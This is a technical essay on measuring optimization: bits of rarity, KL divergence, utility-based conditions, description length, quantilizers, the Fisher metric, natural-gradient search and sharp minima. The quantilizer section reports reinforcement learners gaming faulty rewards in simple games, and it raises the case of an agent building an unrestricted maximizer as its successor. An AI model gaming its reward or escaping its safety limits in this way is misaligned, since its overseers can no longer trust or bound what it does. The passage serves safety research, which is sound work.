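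| 100 | 0.2 bits | 1.6 bits | 6.8 bits |
| 900 | 3.3 bits | 6.0 bits | 13.1 bits |
| 990 | 6.6 bits | 9.4 bits | 16.6 bits |

If the default is uniform in x (first column), the probability of doing at least as well as an output of 900 is 100/999, or about 10%. If it is uniform in log x (second column), the probability is log(1000/900)/log(1000), or about 1.5%. The choice of default can also change which improvement looks bigger. Going from 100 to 900 adds slightly fewer bits than going from 900 to 990 under the first default, but more under the second.

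This is consistent with the invariance, because the three columns use different default distributions, each of which gives the same scores in any coordinates. If the default is uniform in x and we switch to log x, we have to transform the distribution too, which makes it denser towards the top of the log scale. An output of at least 900 then still has a probability of 10%. Coordinates affect the score only if we use them to choose the default, by assuming that whichever variable we wrote down is uniformly distributed.

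Counting outcomes has the same weakness. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which they break in different ways. If the list has 1,023 outcomes of the second kind and we treat all its entries as equally likely, a system that prefers the laws to hold scores 10 bits of optimization without doing anything.

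The more recent *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also starts from a passive baseline. It measures how much a system raises the probability of histories that are rare under that baseline and valid by a standard that depends on the domain. In a continuous space every exact history has probability zero, so the proposal divides the space into cells and looks for valid cells with a low baseline probability. Choosing the cells again involves choosing a parametrization, because cells of equal width in x have unequal widths in log x, and a narrower cell is usually less probable.

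### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy may seem a more natural way to measure how far an optimizer has narrowed down the outcomes. For a finite list of outcomes it is −Σ p log₂ p, which depends only on the probabilities. A continuous variable has a probability density p(x) instead, and its entropy is

h = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

A density is probability per unit of x, so changing the units changes its value. A position spread evenly over 8 metres has an entropy of 3 bits in metres and about −7 bits in kilometres. In general, switching from x to y = g(x) divides the density at each point by |g′(x)|, the rate at which y changes with x, and adds the average of log₂|g′(x)| to the entropy.

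The KL divergence compares two distributions:

D(p‖q) = ∫ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

The divergence between p and q is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, so the divergence stays the same.

For example, suppose the default output is uniform between 1 and 1,000, and a better machine makes it uniform between 900 and 1,000.

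| Coordinate | Entropy before | Entropy after | Fall in entropy | KL divergence of the new distribution from the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 9.96 | 6.64 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| ln x | 1.43 | −3.25 | 4.68 | 3.32 |

The divergence equals the optimization power of reaching 900, and the same holds for any threshold x. If we discard every outcome worse than x and rescale the rest of the default distribution to add up to 1, every remaining probability is divided by P(at least as good as x). The logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is then OP(x) for every remaining outcome, so the divergence is also OP(x). KL divergence between very close distributions also gives rise to the Fisher metric, which comes up later.

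### Six conditions and what they leave

Optimization power ignores how much better one outcome is than another. MacDermott and Oldenziel think that achieving the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. Making that distinction requires utilities. They also want to score actions, but actions usually lead to gambles, and Yudkowsky's measure gives odd results if we simply average the bits.

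Take three outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, equally likely by default. They score 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits.

| What happens | Expected utility | Average optimization power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| A coin toss between the worst and the best | 2 | 0.79 bits |

The option with the highest expected utility gets the fewest bits, and the one with the lowest gets the most. Averaging the bits treats them as utilities, which is another case of transforming before averaging. Here, though, the default distribution determines the shape of the transformation, regardless of what the agent wants.

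Earlier attempts to include utilities have their own problems. Alex Altair's measure in effect divides the gain in expected utility by the size of the default expected utility. A rise from 10 to 20 is then a gain of 100%, but adding 90 to every utility, which changes no preference, reduces the gain to 10%. This is the same mistake as calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C. MacDermott and Oldenziel measured every utility from the worst outcome and asked what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. That fixes the zero point, but adding a terrible outcome that never happens changes the score, and a measure shouldn't depend on impossible outcomes. They write that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula it pushes the score towards Yudkowsky's, because all the real outcomes end up about equally far above the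 worst one.

They then listed what they wanted from a measure. It assigns a number to a default distribution p, the distribution pₐ that results from an action, and a utility function u. Their first six conditions are:

- Continuity: small changes in p, pₐ or u make only small changes in the score.
- Scaling: multiplying u by a positive constant changes nothing.
- Translation: adding a constant to u changes nothing.
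- Zero: an action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores 0.
- Monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Convex-linearity: if a coin, fair or biased, decides between two actions, the score is the corresponding weighted average of their scores.

The seventh condition is that the measure be interesting and not weird, and in particular not merely repeat expected utility. Their main result is that measures meeting the first six conditions more or less repeat expected utility.

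The proof uses the uniqueness of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. By convex-linearity, the score of an action is the expectation of some score s(x) for individual outcomes. By monotonicity, the expectation of s ranks all gambles exactly as the expectation of u does. The uniqueness theorem then implies that s = au + b, with a > 0, and the zero condition fixes b. What remains is

score = a · (E[u] after the action − E[u] by default).

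The number *a* can depend on *p* and *u*, which leaves some freedom in choosing it. One commenter suggests expressing the gain in standard deviations of the default utility, so that *a* is the reciprocal of that standard deviation. But the conditions don't favour this unit over others, such as the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. MacDermott and Oldenziel regard the result as moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions, though they admit that a subtler choice of *a* might work.

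Strictly speaking, the first six conditions contradict each other unless we exclude constant utilities, which describe an agent that is indifferent to everything. By the scaling condition, dividing u by ever larger numbers never changes an action's score. But the scaled utility approaches a constant, for which every action must score 0, so any nonzero score would jump to 0 at the limit and violate continuity. Excluding constant utilities doesn't affect the argument about a.

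Yudkowsky's measure satisfies scaling, translation and convex-linearity but fails the other three. It isn't continuous because the score jumps when outcomes tie. If the third best of eight outcomes gradually improves until it equals the second best, the score for the second best suddenly drops from 2 bits to 1.4. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* would accept these failures. In the commenter's view, optimization only means moving up an ordering, and utilities matter for agents, which have to choose between uncertain prospects.

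### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant suggested a measure that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the rest. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whatever anyone wants. The amount of optimization is then the smallest disturbance that would do at least as well as the action did. With KL divergence as the disturbance, an action that raises expected utility scores

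min D(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with an expected utility at least as high as that of pₐ.

If the action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, and the size of the score is the smallest disturbance needed to return expected utility to the default level. A robot that tidies a room and also rearranges the books at random gets credit only for the tidying, because a smaller disturbance would have made the room just as tidy.

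KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of p and p′ matters a lot here. Suppose a room is equally likely to end up tidy or untidy by default.

| Chance of a tidy room with the robot | D(p‖p′), the order in the definition | D(p′‖p), the reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.13 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 90% | 0.74 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 2.33 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 99.99% | 5.64 bits | 0.9985 bits |
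| 100% | Infinite | 1 bit |

With the order in the definition, raising the probability from 99% to 99.99% counts for more than the entire increase up to 99%. With the reverse order, it counts for almost nothing, and guaranteeing the best outcome gets the same score as under Yudkowsky's measure. The two orders therefore give different results for an agent that keeps using resources to make an almost certain outcome more certain. Relabelling the outcomes affects neither, so invariance can't determine which to use.

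The table also shows that Garrabrant's measure is not convex-linear. If a coin flip decides between leaving the room alone and sending in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of a tidy room is 70%. A convex-linear measure would give this mixture half of the robot's 0.74 bits, or 0.37, but Garrabrant's gives 0.13. As a result, it can assign a number of bits only to a whole distribution, not to an individual outcome.

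The measure ranks distributions by expected utility, so it is more sensitive to changes in the value scale than Yudkowsky's. With the three equally likely outcomes from before, getting the middle one for certain has a positive score if the utilities are 0, 3 and 4. If they are 0, 1 and 4, the same action lowers expected utility from 1.67 to 1 and has a negative score. By Yudkowsky's measure, the action has 0.58 bits of optimization power in both cases.

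### Utility as description length

There is another way to get bits out of utilities, which doesn't start from a default distribution. In information theory, the best code for a distribution P uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for outcome x, so common outcomes get short descriptions. John Wentworth, or johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, turns this around by giving the shortest descriptions to the outcomes the agent prefers. For a finite set of outcomes, let

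P(x) = 2^(αu(x))/Z,

where α is any positive number and Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of x then has a length of log₂ Z − αu(x). Since log₂ Z is the same for every outcome, maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing the expected length.

Wentworth splits the expected length into the entropy of the actual outcomes and their KL divergence from P. If the entropy is fixed, the agent is making the world resemble the model P as closely as possible. This gives the utility function a meaning of its own, because it describes what the agent is steering towards.

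But the number of bits depends on α, and preferences don't determine α.

| Utility | Description length with α = 1 | Description length with α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.64 bits | 8.33 bits |
| 3 | 1.64 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 4 | 0.64 bits | 0.33 bits |

Going from the worst outcome to the best saves 4 bits in one column and 8 in the other. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the extra bits are extra units of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the bits saved. The equivalence is exact, but it can't be used to measure how much optimization has taken place. Cross and colleagues use a similar formula for what they call a Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the initial probability of each state by an exponential function of its value and then rescales. Their "optimizing power" is the multiplier k in the exponent. If two states start out equally likely and have values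 of 0 and 1, k = 1 gives the better state a probability of 73%. If the values are 0 and 10 instead, the same k gives it 99.995%.

A commenter asked Wentworth how the equivalence could hold for unbounded utilities, since a description can't be shorter than zero bits. If utility is the number of clips, the sum Z is infinite and no such code exists. Wentworth's answer is to leave out Z and say only how many more or fewer bits one outcome needs than another. The problem is that Z is infinite, which can happen even when utility is bounded. The capped score n/(n + 10) never exceeds 1, but each term of its sum is at least 1, so Z is infinite if there are infinitely many possible piles. A utility of −n has no lower limit, but its terms shrink fast enough for Z to be finite.

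Bits don't measure effort either. Another commenter describes a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes and ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row and another wants them in the top row. Each wants one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, which is 44 bits if all arrangements are equally likely. But filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replies that the energy used for lifting has other uses, so the difference would appear if we included the rest of the world in the description. That is reasonable, but it means that a count of bits for one part of the world is a poor measure of an agent's effort.

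Measuring in bits can still show progress that is hard to see in a success rate. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures the parts of AI agent systems by how much they shorten the description of a correct answer. It gives the example of a component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, a gain of 90 bits that would be invisible on a plot of success rates. The paper adds that anyone comparing bits across tasks must report the distribution used.

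### Quantilizers

If extremity is rarity under some distribution, a designer could limit it directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this in a paper on quantilizers, written for a 2016 workshop and announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the problem is an expected-utility maximizer instructed to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash.

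A quantilizer needs a base distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, and a fraction q. It works as follows:

1. Sort the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the best, keep actions until their total probability under γ is q. If the last one would take the total past q, keep only part of its probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the probability kept.

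When q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to taking the best action γ allows.

The safety guarantee follows from step 3. The agent divides the probabilities it keeps by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. Let c(a) be a cost of action a that the designer forgot to include in the utility function, and suppose it is never negative. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then

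E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times the expected damage of the base distribution, even if nobody knows how much damage each action does. Suppose a person chooses uniformly at random among 1,000 actions, one of which does damage of 1,000 while the rest do none. The person's expected damage is 1. If the harmful action is among the 100 best by the agent's utility function, the quantilizer takes it 1% of the time, so its expected damage is 10. If the harmful action ranks first, a maximizer always takes it and does damage of 1,000.

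Taylor also proved that this is the best possible guarantee of its kind. If an agent makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all of the cost might lie in that action. Among the agents that respect the limit, a quantilizer gets the highest expected utility, since it moves as much probability as the limit allows to the top of the list. *When to use quantilization* notes that a similar agent, which maximizes utility plus a bonus for common actions, has no such guarantee. It tends to settle on a single action, and if the actions form a continuous range, each one has zero probability under γ.

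When the cut-off doesn't split an action, the quantilizer's KL divergence from γ is log₂(1/q), or 3.3 bits for q = 0.1. But a limit on the divergence isn't enough to limit the expected cost. Suppose an agent raises an action's probability from 10⁻¹² to 1% and scales down the other probabilities proportionally. The divergence is only about 0.3 bits, but if all the cost lies in that action, the expected cost rises by a factor of ten billion. A quantilizer limits the largest ratio of an action's new probability to its base probability, whereas the KL penalties used in training language models limit the average of the log-ratio.

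A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions by expected utility, so any increasing transformation of expected utility leaves its behavior unchanged. Transforming the utilities before averaging can change how risky actions are ranked, but the cost guarantee still holds because its proof doesn't use the utility function. The guarantee is therefore the same whether or not utility is bounded.

It depends on the base distribution instead. Suppose the actions are the outputs between 1 and 1,000 and q is 0.1. The quantilizer picks an output above 900 if γ is uniform in x, above 501 if γ is uniform in log x, and above about 10 if γ is uniform in 1/x.

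*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a good base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where a random pick is probably safe. It then asks where such trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that adjusting q can seem to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Another problem is that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build its successors as quantilizers. Taylor's partial answer is that if handing over to a maximizer is a bizarre action under the base distribution γ, the quantilizer will seldom do it, even when it would raise expected utility.

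MIRI mentions that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, because the ratios for separate decisions multiply. If an agent with q = 0.1 makes ten separate decisions, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. This does no harm if the total damage is the sum of the damage from each decision, but it can if the damage comes from a particular combination of actions.

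Hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. Human demonstrations might contain actions with large hidden harms balanced by others with large hidden benefits, and the quantilizer might keep only the harmful ones. If the hidden reward averages at least −k under the demonstrations and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's average hidden reward is at least −k/q − c(1 − q)/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the worst case is −10 if hidden benefits are impossible and −100 if they can be as large as 10. If hidden benefits have no limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

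Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games with faulty rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its reward was how far it leaned forward. In another, a pinball program could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, an ordinary reinforcement learner got a high reward by exploiting the fault but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it did not predict where the method would help. The quantilizers also learned from a limited number of recorded games, 380 for pinball, so they only approximated the distributions in the proofs.

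### Choosing the default distribution

All these measures except description length need a default or base distribution, and a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that finding it is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. We can express this by giving tacos a lower default probability in the desert, but then the result only restates the judgement of difficulty we used to set that probability.

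The commenters also worry that the measure describes the observer more than the world. Someone who knows exactly how a robot works isn't surprised when it tidies a room. If surprise measures optimization, learning about the robot seems to make it less of an optimizer, and nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knows everything.

The reply is that the measure was always meant to be relative to particular beliefs of an observer. Yudkowsky describes it as how surprised you would be by the outcome if you assumed no optimizer was present. MacDermott and Oldenziel's example of a room-tidying robot shows why knowledge doesn't make the score vanish. An observer thinks the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so when the robot tidies it, the outcome scores 11 bits. Learning more about the robot doesn't change the score, because that probability assumes the robot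 is absent, and the score rises if the observer learns that the room would certainly have stayed untidy.

This answers the worry about knowledge, but it can still be difficult for the observer to imagine the world without the optimizer. Yudkowsky's example of an optimizer is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. If the friend turned at random at every junction, they would be very unlikely to arrive. But to use random turning as the default, he has to identify the friend's wish to reach the airport and remove it while keeping the car, the roads and the friend's ability to drive. So he can use the measure to work out how much a known optimizer achieved, but it is less useful for detecting one.

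A high score isn't necessarily evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares the score to a p-value, the probability of a result at least as striking as the observed one if nothing is going on. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though the chance of scoring at least that high without one is only 1 in 1,024. To judge the evidence, we need to know how probable the outcome would be with an optimizer as well as without one.

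Where an experiment is possible, we can measure the default instead of imagining it, by leaving the same messy room alone many times and recording how often it ends up tidy. We can then repeat the trials with the robot. But large scores need a lot of data. If the room stays untidy in all of 100 trials without the robot, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of ending up tidy is below about 3%, which supports a score of 5 bits. Supporting a score of 11 bits would take about 6,000 such trials.

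Two observers can still disagree about the score. If one thinks the owner's flatmate would have tidied the room half the time, that observer gives the robot 1 bit, while the other gives it 11. Their disagreement is about the flatmate's behavior, so they could settle it by watching the flatmate.

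## Distances and steps that do not depend on coordinates

Optimization power compares a result with a default. Many optimizers, including those that train neural networks, reach their results by making many small adjustments to a policy's parameters. We need a distance between policies to measure how far such an optimizer has gone. The optimizer also uses a distance to choose each adjustment, and the usual one depends on the parametrization.

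The standard method, gradient ascent, changes each parameter in proportion to how fast the objective rises with it. Suppose the policy is a coin that lands heads with probability p, and heads has a utility of 1 and tails 0, so the expected utility is p. If p is the parameter, the objective rises with it at a rate of 1 everywhere. If the parameter is the log-odds, the rate is p(1 − p), because that is how much p rises per unit of log-odds. Converting the step back into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, so p rises at a rate of p²(1 − p)².

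| Current p | Speed of p, ascent in p | Speed of p, ascent in log-odds | Speed of p, natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

With one coin, the parametrization affects only the speed of ascent, but with two it also affects the route. Suppose the coins start with probabilities of heads of 0.5 and 0.9, and utility is the number of heads. Ascent in the probabilities raises both at the same rate, so the second reaches 1 when the first reaches 0.6. Ascent in the log-odds initially raises the first probability almost eight times as fast as the second.

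Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) explain in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* that gradient ascent depends on the choice of parameters because it finds the largest improvement for a step of a given length. If we measure length by the change in the parameters, new parameters change which steps count as short. Ordinary gradient ascent therefore improves the objective while changing the numerical values of the parameters as little as possible, which Ollivier and colleagues consider "of little interest".

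### The Fisher metric and the natural gradient

We can avoid this by measuring the length of a step by its effect on the probabilities of outcomes. KL divergence, which the previous section used to measure disturbance, depends only on the two distributions. For a small change δ in a parameter θ, and with natural logarithms,

D(P_{θ+δ}‖P_θ) ≈ ½ I(θ)δ².

I(θ) is the Fisher information, and the Fisher metric gives the step a length of √I(θ) · |δ|. With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix. To compute it for one parameter, we take the rate at which log P(x) changes with θ, square it, and average over the outcomes x. For the coin, the rate is 1/p for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails, so

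I(p) = p · (1/p²) + (1 − p) · (1/(1 − p)²) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

Two coins are far apart by this measure if a few tosses can distinguish them. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 covers a distance of 0.020, and moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 covers 0.083, about 4.2 times as far. The number of tosses needed to detect a small change scales with the inverse square of the distance, so the first change takes roughly 17 times as many tosses to detect as the second. The two changes are equal in p, but in log-odds the second is about 17 times as large as the first.

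The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed for machine learning in 1998, is the ordinary gradient divided by the Fisher information, or multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix if there are several parameters. It points in the direction that raises the objective most for a given small KL divergence. For the coin, with p as the parameter, the ordinary gradient is 1 and the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the natural gradient is p(1 − p) and p rises at that rate. With log-odds as the parameter, the ordinary gradient and the Fisher information are both p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 1. When the log-odds rise at a rate of 1, p rises at p(1 − p), the same rate as before.

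Natural gradient steps taken in p and in log-odds agree exactly only if they are infinitely small. From p = 0.9, a step of size 0.1 leads to 0.9090 in p and to 0.9086 in log-odds. A step of size 2 leads to 1.08 in p, which isn't a valid probability, and to 0.985 in log-odds. Making the step ten times smaller makes the disagreement about a hundred times smaller. With the ordinary gradient, the disagreement can be as large as the steps.

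Bensadon (2013), in *Black-box optimization using geodesics in statistical manifolds*, attributes the remaining disagreement to moving in a straight line, since a path that is straight in one parametrization is curved in another. Bensadon instead follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line for the Fisher metric. A geodesic step of size 2 from 0.9 leads to 0.9995 in any parametrization. But geodesics are often hard to calculate, and Bensadon's experiments suggest that the step size must still be chosen carefully.

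### Searching by rank

Ollivier and colleagues build a search method on the natural gradient, which they call information-geometric optimization (IGO). It keeps a probability distribution over possible solutions and shifts it towards better ones. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw some solutions from the current distribution.
2. Rank them by the objective.
3. Give each solution a weight that depends only on its rank, such as equal weights for the best fifth and zero for the rest.
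4. Adjust the parameters along the natural gradient to make the solutions with high weights more probable.

Suppose each solution is a row of switches, each with its own probability of being on. If one switch has a probability of 0.5 but is on in 80% of the best solutions, a step of size 0.1 raises its probability to 0.53, provided the weights add up to 1. In this case IGO reproduces population-based incremental learning, an algorithm from the 1990s. With normal distributions, it reproduces a version of CMA-ES, a well-known method for searching continuous spaces.

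IGO was designed to have three kinds of invariance, which correspond to the three kinds of relabelling. The first is invariance to the value scale. Replacing the objective with any increasing function of it doesn't change the ranks, so it doesn't affect the search, even with few samples and large steps. The natural gradient of an expected value lacks this invariance, because multiplying the objective by ten makes the search move ten times as fast.

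Ignoring the value scale is a drawback when results are uncertain. In the earlier choice between 10 clips for certain and a 1% chance of 2,000, suppose the search starts by trying each option half the time and ranks every trial by the number of clips it yields. If it keeps the best half of the trials, 99% of those come from the certain option, so the search shifts towards that option. If it keeps only the best 0.5%, they all come from the gamble, so it shifts towards the gamble. The fraction it keeps determines which option it favours, and the result would be the same if the prize were 11 clips or 2 billion. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this invariance, because its choices between gambles depend on the value scale. Ollivier and colleagues prove that, for very small steps and very large samples, IGO steadily improves a quantile of the results, such as the median.

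The invariance under a change of parameters comes from the natural gradient, so it is exact for infinitely small steps and approximate for larger ones. If the change only rescales, mixes or shifts the parameters, the invariance is exact at any step size.

The remaining invariance is to changes of coordinates in the search space, and it holds only if the change turns every distribution in the chosen family into another member of the family. Normal distributions stay normal under any affine change, such as switching from litres to gallons. Akimoto and Ollivier point out in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (2013) that a smaller family allows fewer changes. If the normal distributions must have the same spread in every direction, we can shift or rotate the axes, but stretching one axis produces a distribution outside the family.

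A search for the best machine speed shows what the restriction excludes. Hours per clip don't have a normal distribution if clips per hour do, so searching with normal distributions over clips per hour is different from searching with normal distributions over hours per clip, even though both searches follow the natural gradient. The search therefore still depends on the choice of coordinates through the choice of family, much as our measure of rarity did through the default distribution.

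An experiment by Ollivier and colleagues shows that the ordinary gradient's dependence on coordinates can affect the final result. They searched 40-bit strings for the two optima of a function, using distributions from a restricted Boltzmann machine. In this model, a hidden variable, either 0 or 1, influences all the bits, so the model can put one cluster of strings at each optimum. In most runs, IGO ended with probability on both optima. The ordinary gradient found only one optimum in all 300 runs, and it always lost the cluster for hidden value 0. Nothing in the problem distinguishes the two hidden values, and swapping them gives another machine of the same kind. But the swap changes the ordinary distances between parameters, so the ordinary gradient treats the two values differently.

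A symmetrical method could still have settled on either optimum at random, so the natural gradient's success at keeping both needs further explanation. Ollivier and colleagues prove that a natural-gradient search starting from a uniform distribution gives up as little entropy as possible for the improvement it makes, though this guarantee covers only the beginning of the search.

### How far away certainty is

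The agent with the order for 100 paperclips kept spending resources to make an almost certain result more certain. Whether it went a long way depends on how far certainty is from where it started. For a coin, the Fisher distance from p = 0.5 to p = 1 is the integral of √I(p):

∫ dp/√(p(1 − p)) from 0.5 to 1 = π/2 ≈ 1.57.

| Measure, starting from a fair coin | To p = 0.9 | To p = 0.999 | To p = 1 |
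| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in p | 0.4 | 0.499 | 0.5 |
| Difference in log-odds | 2.20 | 6.91 | Infinite |
| Fisher distance | 0.93 | 1.51 | 1.57 |
| D(new coin‖fair coin) | 0.53 bits | 0.99 bits | 1 bit |
| D(fair coin‖new coin) | 0.74 bits | 3.98 bits | Infinite |

The Fisher distance and both KL divergences are coordinate-free, but they differ on whether certainty is infinitely far away. They can also be counterintuitive. The jump from 99.99% to 99.9999% that seemed excessive covers a Fisher distance of only 0.018, about the same as going from 50% to 50.9%. It would take many thousands of tosses to tell coins with these two probabilities apart, so by this standard the change is very small. In log-odds, the same jump is half as long as the distance from 50% to 99.99%.

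A short distance doesn't guarantee a quick arrival, either. Under the natural gradient, the coin's log-odds rise at a constant rate, so the coin never becomes certain to land heads, even though certainty is only 1.57 away. Ordinary gradient ascent in p reaches certainty after half a unit of time.

Certainty can also be infinitely far away by the Fisher metric. For a normal distribution with a fixed mean and standard deviation σ, the formula in Bensadon's paper gives a Fisher information of 2/σ² for σ. The distance between two values of σ is then √2 times the logarithm of their ratio. Every tenfold reduction covers the same distance, about 3.26, so no finite distance reaches zero variance. In Armstrong's example of an AI that makes a factory's output more predictable, cutting the standard deviation from 5 widgets to 0.1 covers a distance of about 5.5.

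The coin and the factory differ because of what an observer could notice. A coin that lands heads 99.99% of the time looks like a two-headed coin for thousands of tosses. But an observer who can measure output to any precision can easily tell a standard deviation of 0.1 from one of 0.01, and 0.01 from 0.001. If we record output only in whole widgets, the observer can no longer easily tell these apart. The shortest path from a standard deviation of 5 to a guaranteed 100 widgets, through all distributions over whole numbers, is then only about 2.6 long. Whether certainty is at a finite distance can therefore depend on how finely we describe outcomes.

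Ollivier and colleagues show that IGO has a maximum speed in the Fisher metric. If IGO gives the best fifth of solutions a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, the speed never exceeds 0.4 per unit of time. With normal distributions, a continuous search therefore never reaches zero variance, but a search in finite steps can. Suppose σ is 1 and falling at a rate of 0.5. A step of size 1 in σ reduces σ to 0.5. The variance, σ², is falling at a rate of 1, so the same step in the variance reduces it to zero, and the search collapses to a single point. A geodesic step of the same size leaves σ at 0.61.

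### Why the Fisher metric is singled out

Ollivier and colleagues describe the Fisher metric as essentially the only way to get a gradient that doesn't depend on the parametrization. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, reply that any metric gives such a gradient, as long as we convert the metric along with the parameters. Suppose we define the distance between two coins as the difference in their log-odds. Someone who works with p can use the same distance by giving a small step δ a length of δ/(p(1 − p)). Steepest ascent then follows the third column of the first table in either parametrization. Ordinary gradient ascent seems to depend on coordinates because people leave the metric out of the formula, and so use a different one whenever they change parameters.

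The argument is correct, so invariance under a change of parameters can't be the reason for preferring the Fisher metric. A better reason is a theorem Nikolai Chentsov published in 1972 about how distances should behave when we describe outcomes in more or less detail. Suppose that whenever our coin lands heads, we also toss a fair coin and write down "heads, red" or "heads, blue". The colour contains no information about p, so it shouldn't change the distance between two values of p. Chentsov proved that, for distributions over finitely many outcomes, the Fisher metric and its constant multiples are the only metrics that always meet this requirement.

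We can check one case with the coin. The Fisher information is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared rate at which the outcome's probability changes, divided by that probability. Heads originally contributes 1/p. After the split, each of the two kinds of heads has probability p/2, which changes at a rate of 1/2, so each contributes (1/4)/(p/2) = 1/(2p). Together they still contribute 1/p. With the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, a small change δ in p would have a length of 1.41δ before the split and 1.22δ afterwards.

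In this theorem, a metric is a rule for measuring very small steps, which we can add up along a path. KL divergence also passes the test of the red and blue heads, but it isn't a metric in this sense, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. The Fisher metric comes from KL divergence, so the two match for small steps, but they can differ completely for large ones, as they do for steps to certainty.

The theorem's requirement also limits what the Fisher metric can measure. The metric measures how easily data distinguish two distributions, regardless of how much the outcomes matter. Raising the probability of an event from zero to 1% covers a distance of 0.20, whether the event is a late delivery of paperclips or a flood that destroys a town. Changing the colour of all the paperclips from red to blue covers a distance of 3.14, the largest possible. A distance that reflects harm requires additional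 information about harm, because the probabilities don't contain it.

### The dispute over sharp minima

Neural network researchers have already argued at length about a property that seemed to belong to a solution but turned out to depend on its parametrization. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors on the training data. A minimum is flat if the loss hardly rises when we move the weights a little, and sharp if it rises steeply. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks at flat minima generalize better (do better on new data) because they tolerate imprecise weights and so have short descriptions. Later experiments found that minima that generalized well tended to be flatter.

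In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that most definitions of flatness can't support this explanation. They studied networks whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. These networks allow the rescaling mentioned earlier, where a change in one layer's weights cancels a change in the next layer's. The smallest example has one weight a followed by one weight b, and turns a positive input x into abx. If the correct output is x, the loss for an input of 1 is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1.

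| Weights (a, b) | Output for input x | Largest curvature of the loss | Loss after adding 0.1 to b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | x | 4 | 0.01 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 200 | 1 |
| (100, 0.01) | x | 20,000 | 100 |

All three networks compute the same function, so they generalize equally well, but the last minimum is thousands of times as sharp as the first. Dinh and colleagues proved that nearly every minimum of such a network has equivalents that are as sharp as we like. If we define flatness as the volume of the region where the loss stays low, all the minima are infinitely flat, because the region stretches along the whole curve of equivalent weights. They also found that a suitable change of parametrization can make one minimum look flatter or sharper than the others. They concluded that the original argument went wrong when it replaced KL divergence, which such changes do not affect,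 with flatness.

These results ruled out flatness as an explanation unless the parametrization is specified. Ordinary flatness could still be informative in practice, because training might seldom end at lopsided weights such as (100, 0.01).

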